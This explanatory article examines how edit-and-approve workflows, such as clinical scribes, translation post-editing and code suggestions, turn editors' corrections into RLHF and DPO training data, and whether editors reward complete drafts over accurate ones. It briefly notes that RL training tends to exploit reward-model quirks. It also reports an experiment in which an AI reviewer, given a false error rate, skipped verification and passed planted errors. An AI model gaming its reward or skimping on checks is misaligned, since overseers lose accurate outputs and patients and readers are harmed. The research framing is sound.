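# How an edit-and-approve workflow changes what human raters reward

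## What is an edit-and-approve workflow, and how does it produce training data?

In an edit-and-approve workflow, an AI system writes a draft, and a person corrects it and approves it for use. This person, called the editor or overseer, is responsible for the text once it is released. A company using this workflow can keep the drafts and corrections and train later models on them. The quality of those models then depends partly on what editors reward when they correct and approve drafts, which may differ from what the text's eventual readers need.

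In medicine, for example, an ambient scribe is a program that records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the clinical note. *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, by Oberst, Liang and Lipton, describes the design used by Abridge, a company that sells such a scribe. One model turns the audio into a transcript, and another turns the transcript into a draft note. The doctor reads the draft, makes any necessary changes and signs the note into the patient's electronic health record. The American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons reminds its readers that physicians remain responsible for reviewing, editing and validating these notes.

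The changes are often small and specific. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), Guo, Hu and colleagues compared drafts with final versions for 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. In one example, the draft gave the dose of Keppra, an anti-seizure drug, as "one pump BID" (twice a day), and the clinician changed it to "500 mg BID". Another clinician changed "due to" to "likely due to". Most of the 1,804 word-level changes in the sample involved clinical content. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 units, of which 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders and 27.3% involved medication, while only 4.1% adjusted how certain the note sounded. But they sampled only notes that a clinician had edited and didn't check either version against the recording, so their counts don't show how many changes fixed a real error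 or how many errors remained.

After the doctor signs, the developer can keep a record of the context the model worked from (here the transcript), the draft, and the signed text. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) uses this triple as the basic unit of training data. If the doctor signs the draft unchanged, the paper counts that as an "empty edit".

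Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 encounters from a commercial scribe, covering more than 50 specialties at several US institutions between 2023 and 2026. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contain at least one edit that nothing in the model's input supports. This estimate is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers reviewed 20 by hand and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives 45.6%. These edits may still be correct, since the doctor may have seen a lab result that never reached the model. But the signed notes therefore mix corrections of the model's mistakes with additions the model had no way of making.

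It is harder to establish how much companies already train on these records. Oberst and colleagues write that edits give Abridge "a rich signal for modeling purposes", but we can't tell from this which models learn from the edits or how. Jeong and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with Abridge, used simulated edits in their training experiments because no real clinician edits are public.

The same arrangement turns up well outside the consulting room:

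- At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, a model suggests headlines and other details for about 200 new articles a day and journalists check them, according to Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*.
- Hospitals use language models to draft discharge summaries and replies to patients' messages, which clinicians revise before filing or sending them, as Jeong and colleagues note.
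- Coding assistants propose changes that a programmer revises and accepts, and the company behind the code editor Cursor trains models on how its users behave.

An edit-and-approve workflow does not have to produce training data. Trattner's article, for instance, is about the cost of checking, not what happens to the corrections afterwards.

### How human judgements train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use human judgements to change a model's behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, the developer starts with a language model that can already follow requests. Second, people compare outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these records, the preference data, to train a separate model, the reward model, to predict how people would judge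 an output. Third, the language model writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that turns its reading of a text into a single number, r. To learn from comparisons it needs some rule that connects these numbers to choices. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers text A to text B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

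P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each note a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring note about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the pairs. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy will raise the score if raters mostly pick the more accurate of two notes, just as length will if they mostly pick the longer one.

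In the last step, the developer trains the language model to earn the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, scaled by a constant β. Without a limit like this, training tends to exploit the reward model's quirks, because the reward model only approximates people's choices.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, takes the same pairs and aims at the same objective but skips the separate reward model. It relies on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the best language model under the penalised objective has a known formula, and by running that formula backwards one can read a reward off the language model itself:

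r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the language model gives output y for prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The leftover term is the same for both outputs in a pair, so subtracting their scores cancels it. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry rule leaves a loss that contains only the language model and the frozen copy, and each training step widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected texts. Both routes have the same weakness in an edit-and-approve workflow, because they take the pairs as given and can pass a preference in the pairs on to the model.

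*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes human feedback as partial, noisy observations of an underlying utility function, a fixed scale of what people want. Random noise in the pairs mostly averages out over many comparisons. A shift in what raters want, caused by the work itself, would not average out, and more data would only strengthen its effect on the reward model. Lambert also cautions that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative on the screen.

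RLHF is now one of several training stages. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a model when an automatic check confirms its answer. Clinical notes can't be checked this way, so their quality probably depends more on what people preferred or accepted.

### What an editor's work leaves on record

The doctor with the Keppra note never compared two drafts, and yet the log contains a pair. A developer can label the signed note as chosen and the draft as rejected and hand both to DPO. Misra and colleagues point out that the same correction can also serve as a text to imitate, or as a cost that the model should learn to reduce (the formulas come with the discussion of rewards). Four kinds of signal are available in all:

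| Signal | What it looks like in the clinical case |
| --- | --- |
| Choice between drafts | A clinician sees two notes for one visit and picks one |
| Edited text | The version of the note that the doctor signed |
| Amount of editing, or edit cost | The number of characters or words the doctor changed, or the time it took |
| Approval | The signature, with or without changes |

Some companies also ask for explicit ratings. Oberst and colleagues report that Abridge collects star ratings and written comments, along with what they call passive feedback, the edits a clinician needs to make to finalise a note. Passive feedback is plentiful because clinicians make these edits anyway.

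### The reader, the judge and the editor

Suppose the scribe could offer two drafts of the note for the epilepsy visit. Draft A is fluent and covers everything, but it states the wrong dose of Keppra. Every statement in Draft B is correct, but it has no follow-up plan, and a line at the end marks the omission. Draft A has higher completeness, the share of what the task calls for that the draft contains. Draft B has higher accuracy, the share of its claims that are true or supported by the source. The wrong dose is a plausible error because it reads as if it were correct. The missing plan is an omission, and more specifically a marked gap, because the draft includes a line pointing it out.

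Which draft is better depends on what a person has to do with it. A reader who wasn't at the visit, such as a pharmacist or a neurologist who sees the patient next month, has to rely on the text. For this reader, the wrong dose is dangerous, while the marked gap is a nuisance that a phone call can fix. Guo and colleagues warn that later readers have difficulty detecting discrepancies in a broadly plausible draft, and that these discrepancies spread when someone copies the note forward.

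A judge compares texts but does not edit them. Before Abridge releases a new system, licensed clinicians compare two notes side by side without knowing which system wrote each one. Annotators whom AI companies hire to produce preference data do much the same job. A judge may weigh a wrong dose heavily or fail to notice it, but does not have to write a plan that a note left out.

The editor has to write a paragraph to fix draft B, but only has to change one number in draft A, or nothing if they miss the error. Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional newspaper, uses AI to write short versions of finished stories. Its development editor told Trattner that a reporter who knows the story can check the short version in anything from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, while writing one by hand takes three to five minutes. These are one person's rough estimates, and the newspaper helps fund Trattner's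 research centre, but it is unsurprising that reporters can check a summary of their own story faster than they can write one.

A rater is anyone whose judgements a developer uses to train or evaluate a model. Judges are raters by design, and editors become raters when a company uses their edits or approvals in this way, whatever their purpose in editing. Misra and colleagues expect users' edits to be of reasonable quality because users need the result, whereas hired annotators do an artificial task for pay. That seems right, but the need to finish the document might also lead an editor to favour draft A.

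### The claim under examination

The concern about edit-and-approve workflows is a chain with three links:

1. **Changed preference.** People who expect to edit come to favour drafts that are complete and need little work, even over drafts with fewer errors.
2. **Missed errors.** When they edit, some plausible errors escape them and survive into the approved text.
3. **Effect on the trained model.** Training on the resulting choices, edits or approvals makes the model's later drafts less accurate.

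Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. Editors could miss many errors simply because proofreading is hard, without any change in what they prefer, and the approved texts would still carry those errors into the training data. An editor might also pick draft A for convenience and then correct the dose. The signed note would be sound, but the record of the choice would still favour the draft with the error. Both human effects could also be real without harming the trained model, if the developer filters the data or other stages of training counteract them.

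Each of these claims needs a different kind of study. To show a changed preference, researchers would have to give the same drafts to people who will edit them and to people who will only judge them, then compare their choices. Lambert lists the effect of work context on preferences as an open question and describes the effect of small interface changes as not well studied. To measure missed errors, researchers have to know where the errors are, usually by planting them, and then calculate the detection rate, the share that editors notice. They can't get this rate from logs of real edits unless someone checks the texts against the source, because a doctor may have left a sentence alone because it was correct or because they skimmed it. To show an effect on the trained model, a developer has to train on such feedback and compare the resulting model's accuracy with that of the starting model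 or a model trained on different feedback. Even a clear result would come from one training recipe, and the same edits might do more or less damage under another.

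## Why would someone who expects to edit prefer a complete draft to an accurate one?

Filling a gap can take longer than correcting an error, so a careful editor who judges drafts by how much work remains can prefer a complete draft even if it has more errors. A small model helps show how strong this preference is and what it depends on.

### What each draft costs the editor

Suppose the recording of the epilepsy visit is unclear where the doctor sets out the follow-up plan. Two new drafts differ only in how they handle that plan. Draft A includes the model's guess, which is wrong with probability q. Draft B leaves the plan out.

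With draft A, the editor spends k minutes checking the item. If it is wrong, they notice with probability d, the detection rate, and spend c minutes correcting it. With draft B, they notice the gap with probability s and spend w minutes filling it. The expected costs are:

Draft A: k + q·d·c

Draft B: s·w

In this illustration, which uses invented numbers, the guess is wrong 30% of the time, and the editor catches 40% of wrong guesses and 90% of gaps. Checking takes half a minute, a correction takes 3 minutes, and writing the plan takes 5 minutes.

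Draft A: 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.86 minutes

Draft B: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes

Draft B takes the editor about five times as long as draft A. If the model's guess were always wrong, draft A would still take only 1.7 minutes, or 3.5 if the editor caught every error. With these numbers, the editor saves time however badly the model guesses, much as a student gains by guessing in an exam that gives no marks for a blank.

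### What the draft costs everyone else

Counting only the editor's time leaves out the harm done by faults the editor misses. Suppose a wrong plan in the signed note does 30 minutes' worth of harm to the patient and the next doctor, and an unnoticed gap does 5 minutes' worth because someone has to phone and ask.

| | Editor's cost | Users' loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft A | 0.86 | 0.3 × 0.6 × 30 = 5.40 | 6.26 |
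| Draft B | 4.50 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.50 | 5.00 |

Draft A is now the worse draft, but the editor still prefers it. No one is mistaken about the facts. Only the editor chooses between the drafts, and the editor bears the work of editing but not the users' loss.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) prove a more general result of this kind in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to verify the output. In their worked example, success rather than failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution that employs the worker, and the worker's effort counts only 30% as much for the institution as for the worker. A worker who acts rationally on correct beliefs can then delegate too much and check too little for the institution. If both valued success and effort identically, access to AI could not make the institution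 worse off in this model, because the worker would use it only where it helped them both.

### Hidden errors and marked gaps

Draft A takes less of the editor's time as its errors get harder to spot. An editor who caught every wrong plan would spend an average of 1.4 minutes per item, while one who caught none would spend only the 0.5 minutes of checking. But the total time, including time lost to missed errors, would rise from 1.4 minutes to 9.5. Draft A is better overall if the editor catches more than about 56% of the errors, so the choice between drafts depends heavily on the detection rates that researchers have measured for real editors.

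An organisation that judges its AI system by counting corrections has the same problem. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, an analysis of overloaded review in fields such as patent examination, points out that institutions see and respond to only the errors their reviewers detect. In a hundred copies of draft A, thirty plans are wrong, and the editors fix twelve and miss eighteen. If editors were half as likely to catch a new model's wrong guesses, they would fix six and miss twenty-four, and anyone who read only the edit log would think the model had improved.

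A marked gap also takes more of the editor's time than a silent one. If a line in draft B points out that the plan is missing, the editor is sure to notice, and the expected editing time rises from 4.5 minutes to 5. A silent gap that the editor has an even chance of noticing takes only 2.5 minutes on average. With the numbers above, editing time plus expected harm comes to 5 minutes either way, because an unnoticed gap does 5 minutes' harm, the same time it takes to fill. If an unnoticed gap did 15 minutes' harm, the total would be 10 minutes for the silent version and 5 for the marked one, but the silent version would still take less of the editor's time. The model leaves out the time a mark saves the editor in hunting for what is missing. For an editor who reads closely anyway, that saving could outweigh the extra writing.

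### Do real editors face these costs?

An editor has reason to prefer a complete draft to an accurate one only if omissions take more work to fix than errors, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022), five general practitioners listened to 57 mock consultations, then edited five notes for each, four from AI models and one by the doctor who had led the consultation. Editing time correlated more strongly with the number of omissions in a note (0.77) than with the number of incorrect statements (0.54). The researchers suggest that typing a missing statement takes longer than deleting or changing a wrong one.

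That fits the model, but a correlation doesn't show how much effort each item adds. The five doctors also disagreed a good deal about what counted as an omission, since some write thorough notes and others record only the main facts. The researchers could count only the faults that these doctors found.

Checking takes time even when there is nothing to fix. For *Time Is Effort* (2025), Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues timed eight professional editors as they corrected single sentences. Uncorrected sentences took 31 seconds on average, and sentences that a grammar tool had already corrected still took about 27. The editors spent part of that time deciding whether a sentence needed correcting. Checking a follow-up plan against a recording would presumably take longer than checking grammar, but in the example the editor would prefer draft B only if checking took more than 4 minutes.

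Someone who expects to edit should prefer a draft that covers what they would otherwise have to write, but not a longer draft in general, because every sentence adds reading time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives 109 minutes for reviewing an output from GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, and 404 minutes for an expert to do the task from scratch. In the notes that Moramarco and colleagues studied, length had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of incorrect statements and only 0.12 with the number of omissions, so longer notes tended to have more errors without being more complete. An editor gains nothing from a sentence that the task didn't call for and still has to read it.

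The editor in the model is also indifferent to harm, which few doctors are. Doctors sign the note, may see the patient again and can face a complaint. The editor would switch to draft B if they counted more than about 74% of the users' loss as their own. But this calculation keeps the checking time at half a minute, and someone who cared that much about a wrong plan would probably check it for longer.

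### How much checking pays

Lijo, an independent researcher, works out how much longer. The model in *Counting the Bandages* borrows from the theory of search, which US Navy analysts developed in the 1940s. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. Each extra minute finds less than the one before. Write h for the harm that a missed error does and keep c for the cost of correcting one (Lijo uses other letters). Someone who wants to minimise the total, harm included, should check only if the draft's error rate q is above

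q† = κ / (h − c)

Above this threshold, the best checking time is κ·ln(q/q†). In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

As long as the AI is bad enough to be worth checking, errors escape at the rate q†, regardless of the AI's error rate q. If q falls from 30% to 3%, the worker in Lijo's example spends about 11.5 fewer minutes checking each task, but just as many errors get through. This holds exactly only for this detection formula. With the other curves Lijo tried, the escape rate drifted as the AI improved.

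For the follow-up plan, κ is about one minute if half a minute of checking catches 40% of errors. The formula then implies that an editor who counted the full 30 minutes of harm should check the plan for about 2.1 minutes, which would catch 88% of errors. This lowers draft A's total from 6.26 minutes to about 3.95, below draft B's 5.0. A diligent editor would therefore be right to choose draft A, and the harm in the original example came from checking it too lightly. The editor who stops after half a minute acts as if a missed error did about 8 minutes of harm instead of 30.

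An editor can also check too little because they trust the AI too much. In Lijo's example, suppose a worker believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does. If the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold, the worker finishes about 12 minutes sooner per task, but dealing with the extra errors leads to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A worker who overestimates the error rate by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, find a similar asymmetry in a different model, where a worker divides limited time among many projects. Workers who overrate the AI can reduce their effort so much that a stronger system leads to worse joint results, while workers who underrate it only slow the gains.

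Lijo tested the effect of trust on AI reviewers. In each trial, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed a short brief with nine figures about three companies. The brief was either correct or contained one planted error. The model could look up the company filings one line at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

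When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine, switching between error rates of 2% and 5%. Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong when the truth was 30%. Compared with when it knew the true rate, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and the share of final briefs with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. Warning the reviewer to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this warning, it described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

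The reviewer left an error uncorrected only when it never opened a line that would have exposed it. This suggests that the detection rate depends partly on how much effort the reviewer chooses to make, although the experiment covers one AI model with its costs written into the prompt, and people may behave differently.

The closest evidence about people that Lijo discusses is an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. Lijo calculates that the time saved is worth the lost accuracy only if a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have seen little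 at stake in an experiment, and the published data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

If the harm falls on others, an organisation that wants careful editing has to reward the editor for it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, argue that this gets harder as AI gets better, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of their reasoning, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that were fine when errors are rare, so the pay needed to keep them alert rises sharply. A rational firm may then put off adopting better AI, drop the human check and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

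Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics. An employer can see whether an output is correct but not how hard the editor worked. In the simplest version, effort e is a number between 0 and 1. It gives the editor a chance e of catching an AI error and costs them e²/2. The employer pays R for each correct output. If the AI errs with probability q, the final output is correct with probability

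1 − q(1 − e)

so a little more effort raises the editor's expected pay at the rate R·q, and its cost rises at the rate e. The editor stops where the two are equal, at e = R·q. To hold effort at 0.8, the employer must therefore pay 0.8/q per correct output, which is 8 units when the AI errs 10% of the time and 80 units when it errs 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that a more complicated scheme can't avoid the problem. Under any rule that pays only according to accuracy, including random spot checks and bonuses for a good overall record, the pay needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

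This theory fits hired annotators better than doctors, who aren't paid per correct note and have a licence to protect. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone won't keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, but it doesn't measure how much those norms help. Less vigilance isn't always harmful. In Lijo's model, a worker who stops checking once the error rate is below the threshold has made the right decision, and further improvements in the AI then reduce the errors that get through. The paradox is a serious problem when the remaining errors would harm the organisation or its patients far more than the editor.

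Bastani and Cachon also find that vigilance takes less effort when people can tell where the AI is likely to fail, because they can concentrate their checking there. A marked gap gives an editor this information. So an editor who prefers unmarked drafts because they cause less work is rejecting information that would make careful checking manageable.

### When preferring the complete draft is reasonable

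The editor who takes draft A is often right. *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing* (2021) found that editing an existing note was faster than writing one from scratch in almost all cases. The physicians always wrote their own note first, which may have made the editing quicker, and one worried that editing was more mentally demanding even when it took less time. Still, a doctor who has just seen the patient can often recognise a wrong plan quickly.

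The invented example also sits close to the point where the verdict flips. With the half-minute check and everything else held fixed, a modest change in any one of these quantities makes draft A the better draft overall:

| Quantity | In the example | Draft A is better overall if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the guess is wrong | 30% | below about 23% |
| Detection rate | 40% | above about 56% |
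| Harm from a missed error | 30 minutes | below about 23 minutes |
| Time to fill the gap | 5 minutes | above about 6.4 minutes |

If an editor counts all the harm and keeps checking for as long as it is worthwhile, the better draft depends on how long an error takes to find. By Lijo's formula, draft A is better if that takes less than about a minute and a half on average. A doctor can probably find errors that quickly in a plan they dictated an hour ago, but is much less likely to if they have to look up a lab value in another system or if the patient is a colleague's.

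All of these cases assume that someone edits the draft afterwards. If the editor's choice becomes preference data, that data won't include the two minutes of checking that made the choice sensible. A model trained on many such choices may later write for someone who uses the text without checking or editing it. For that reader, the guessed plan does 9 minutes' worth of harm on average, compared with 5 minutes' worth for the missing plan.

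## Do people who will edit a draft value it differently from people who only judge it?

They probably do, but no published study seems to have tested this directly by having editors and judges choose between the same drafts. In such a test, the editors would correct and approve each draft, as physicians did in Google's study of g-AMIE, a medical AI system. If researchers assigned the roles at random and editors picked a fluent note with the wrong Keppra dose more often than judges did, the difference would be the effect of expecting to edit. Varying the instructions in the same experiment could show whether better instructions remove that effect.

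Without that test, the evidence is indirect. It suggests fairly clearly that people who expect to edit favour drafts that look easy to fix, which are usually also more accurate. The evidence that editing leads people to prefer complete drafts with more errors is weaker, partly because people who only judge often like thorough drafts too.

### The best translation and the easiest one to fix

Machine translation has the longest record on this question because professional translators were correcting computer output well before chatbots existed. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples of how a reader's needs can differ from an editor's. In the first, a product review warns people not to buy the product, but the translation omits the word "not". A reader may buy the product as a result, though an editor only has to add one word. In the second,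 the translation garbles a sentence about a battery that lasts six hours and charges in 30 minutes. A reader can still understand it, but an editor has to make at least five changes.

Translation researchers therefore separate adequacy, how well a translation conveys the original's meaning, from usefulness to an editor. *Challenges in Predicting Machine Translation Utility for Human Post-Editors* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2012) gives examples from an annual evaluation of translation systems where the two conflict. One Czech sentence says that only the best of many applicants will fly to the United States. Expert judges ranked a clumsy translation with the right meaning above a smoother one that had "customers" instead of "applicants", but the clumsy one needed twice as many edits (0.40 per word, compared with 0.20).

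The word "customers" is a plausible error, since nothing in the English sentence shows that it is wrong. An editor who checks the Czech can replace it in seconds, but one who reads only the English will probably leave it in. Denkowski and Lavie picked these examples to make their point and did the editing themselves, so the examples don't show how common such conflicts are.

*Learning from human judgments of machine translation output* (Popović, Avramidis and colleagues, 2013) provides better evidence on that. Professional translators worked with nearly 12,000 sentences that several systems had translated between German and English, French or Spanish. In one task, they ranked the outputs by how well the meaning was preserved. In another, they picked the output that would be easiest to edit, and edited it. Of the outputs they picked, 71.7% had ranked first for meaning, 19.1% second and 9.2%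 third or fourth. One of the third-placed picks was "This requires a Schraubendreher". The system had left the German word for screwdriver untranslated, which spoils the sentence for a reader, but an editor only has to replace that word.

More than a quarter of the drafts that translators picked for editing were not the ones they had ranked best. The researchers told them to pick the drafts that were easiest to edit, so this doesn't show that editors favour easy drafts on their own. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because people often rank the same sentences differently on a second attempt. The study gives no figure for how often these translators would have done so.

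The picks also suggest that editors particularly dislike omissions. The drafts that translators picked needed 36% fewer edits overall than the other drafts, but 46% fewer additions of missing words, the largest difference for any kind of edit. The translators' favourite system for editing was a rule-based one. It made 44 severe terminology errors per 100 sentences, compared with 27 and 29 for two statistical systems, but it left words out of only about 10% of its sentences, half as often as the two statistical systems.

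This looks like the preference people worry edit-and-approve workflows will produce, for a complete draft with more wrong terms over a less complete one with fewer. However, the translators also ranked the same rule-based system above both statistical systems when they judged outputs by meaning alone, so their preference for it was not limited to editing.

Passages that judges rate highly also tend to be easier to edit. Scarton and colleagues had adequacy scores for 1,047 passages from crowd workers who did no editing, and paid five professional translators to edit every passage. Editing time per word had a correlation of 0.52 with the adequacy scores, 0.69 with the number of edits and 0.76 with the number of keystrokes. Edits and keystrokes had an advantage in this comparison because they came from the same working sessions as the times. The researchers also checked how well each measure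 from one translator predicted the average time of the other four. The crowd's adequacy scores then predicted editing time about as well as another translator's edits did, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.61 for the scores and 0.45 to 0.62 for the edits.

Expecting to edit can change what people choose only through the effort they foresee, and they foresee it only roughly. Denkowski and Lavie asked an expert translator to rate 180 machine translations of software documentation by how much editing each would need. The ratings had a correlation of at most 0.49 with the edits that translation students then made. One set of students made nearly twice as many edits as another to the same drafts, so editors may also differ in how much work they expect a draft to need.

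Newer systems haven't removed the conflict. Dogru (2026), in *Evaluative Judgement in Teaching AI-based Translation*, analysed an assignment in which 23 final-year translation students in Barcelona each compared four machine translations of a short Wikipedia text and chose one to edit. Two of the translations came from chatbots such as ChatGPT and two from dedicated translation systems. Of the 22 students who handed in a written report, 14 gave less editing work as a reason for their choice. Dogru concludes that students usually chose the translation that was the best basis for editing, which wasn't always the one they thought best apart from editing.

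One student rejected Gemini's version partly because it had restructured the text so much that an editor would have extra work. But the same student chose DeepL over ChatGPT partly because DeepL had avoided an error of meaning, so ease of editing and accuracy were both reasons to choose DeepL's draft. The assignment didn't ask students to name the best finished translation separately, so we don't know how often they would have chosen differently as judges.

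### Editors and judges of the same models

A study of news summaries used separate groups for the two roles. For *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Durmus, Ladhak and Lee recruited 39 crowd workers to edit summaries by four language models of the time. Each editing session covered ten articles, and at the end of it the worker rated how helpful the model had been. Another 18 workers did no editing and only judged a sample of the models' summaries. The two groups came to quite different conclusions about two of the models, TextDavinci and TextBabbage:

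| | TextDavinci | TextBabbage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness, rated by editors (out of 5) | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Average editing per summary, in words | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| Summaries consistent with the article, according to judges | 65% | 89% |
| Relevance, rated by judges (out of 5) | 4.07 | 4.15 |
| Coherence, rated by judges (out of 5) | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The editors found TextDavinci the most helpful of the four models, even though the judges found about a third of its summaries inconsistent with the article. TextBabbage tended to copy long stretches of the article, which probably kept its summaries faithful but didn't make them good drafts. The editors lengthened the summaries of all four models, by 7 to 13 words on average, so it seems that much of their work was adding text.

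This is close to the predicted pattern, but the two groups' ratings aren't directly comparable because the editors rated how much a model had helped them, while the judges rated the text. The software gave each model the summaries the worker had already corrected, and TextDavinci seemed to improve more with these, since its drafts needed less editing as a session went on. Its helpfulness score may partly reflect that improvement. The difference in helpfulness is also uncertain because there were only 20 sessions per model.

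The editors rated each draft for consistency, relevance and coherence, the same qualities the judges rated. Comparing the two sets of ratings would come much closer to a direct test, but the researchers instead compared the judges' ratings with the editors' helpfulness scores and the amount of editing.

### Code that fails its tests but needs little repair

Programmers also value drafts that are wrong but easy to fix. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, recruited 49 programmers at a large technology company and analysed the answers of 46. They saw short Python tasks, each with a correct solution and an attempt by one of five AI models. First they said whether the two pieces of code would behave the same way. Then they learned which one the AI had written, rated how useful it would be as a starting point,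 and estimated how much effort it would take to fix.

Usefulness correlated with low effort at 0.94 and with perceived accuracy at 0.87. Of 213 AI solutions that failed their tests, the programmers rated 90 (42%) as at least somewhat useful. In one example, a function for counting even and odd numbers failed only because it didn't take an absolute value first.

These programmers had a correct solution on the screen, so errors were easy to find, and missing one had no consequences. In the editing model, their detection rate was close to 100%, so an editor in their position does no harm by choosing the draft that is quickest to repair. A doctor checking a note against an hour-old memory of the visit is much less able to find errors.

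The programmers rated the code as a "starting point", wording that already prompted them to think about the work that remained. They only imagined doing that work, and no other group rated the code as a finished product. The researchers also deliberately included many cases where the test result and the similarity to the correct solution disagreed, so the 42% is not an everyday rate.

Correct code also usually needed the least work. The programmers gave a low usefulness score to only 2 of the 77 solutions that passed their tests. Passing the tests correlated more strongly with low effort (0.62) than similarity to the correct solution did (0.48). Someone who picks drafts by how little editing they need will therefore pick many of the same drafts as someone who picks by accuracy.

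Effort influences whether people want AI help even before they see a draft. For *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Lai, Buçinca and colleagues wrote 16 email scenarios that varied in urgency, the effort of composing a reply, the sender's importance and whether the email was routine. Fifty people each saw 15 pairs and said which email they would rather have AI draft. How often they wanted help with a scenario correlated with effort (0.597) but hardly at all with urgency.

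Afterwards, the participants named urgency as the most important factor, though it had no measurable effect on their choices. The researchers call this a complete inversion of preferences. That seems too strong, because effort came a close second in the participants' own rankings (an average rank of 2.18, against 2.06 for urgency). If editors are no better at explaining their choices, a developer can't find out whether the prospect of editing affects their preferences just by asking them.

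About 15% of the reasons that participants typed after each choice mentioned the complexity of the writing, and only 1.3% mentioned how easy the result would be to check. People seem to think much more about the writing a draft saves them than about the checking it requires. But Lai and colleagues studied when people want a draft at all, and someone who wants help with a long email may still prefer the more accurate of two drafts.

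### The option to correct

Experiments on forecasting have used random assignment, which the studies of drafts lack. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict how real school students had ranked in a maths test, and offered a bonus for accuracy. They also provided a statistical model and told participants that its predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles. Some participants had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own. Others could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, or replace half of them.

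People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its predictions. In a second experiment, the size of the permitted changes hardly mattered. In a third, people who could make changes were also more likely to believe that the model predicted better than they did. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) replicated the main result with 180 people. Of those who could adjust the predictions, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't. Explaining how the model worked made no significant difference.

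Being able to correct an output can make people more willing to accept its flaws, and can even raise their opinion of whatever produced it. Saved effort doesn't explain this, because allowing a small adjustment had about the same effect as allowing a large one. Dietvorst and colleagues think people want some control over the result. Editors have that control over every draft, which could make them more lenient than judges, apart from any time they hope to save.

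It is unclear how far this carries over to text. The participants chose between their own predictions and a model's, not between two drafts with different faults. The option to edit might increase people's tolerance of errors and omissions equally, which would leave their choice between two drafts unchanged. The extra tolerance also made forecasts more accurate in the original experiments, because people who could modify the model's predictions relied more on the model, which predicted better than they did.

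### Judges like thorough notes too

A rater who picks a complete draft with more errors may just like thorough drafts. Suppose judges pick such a draft 55% of the time and editors pick it 65% of the time. Only the extra ten percentage points would then come from expecting to edit. Researchers who studied only editors would attribute the whole preference to the workflow, and they couldn't detect the workflow's effect by studying only judges.

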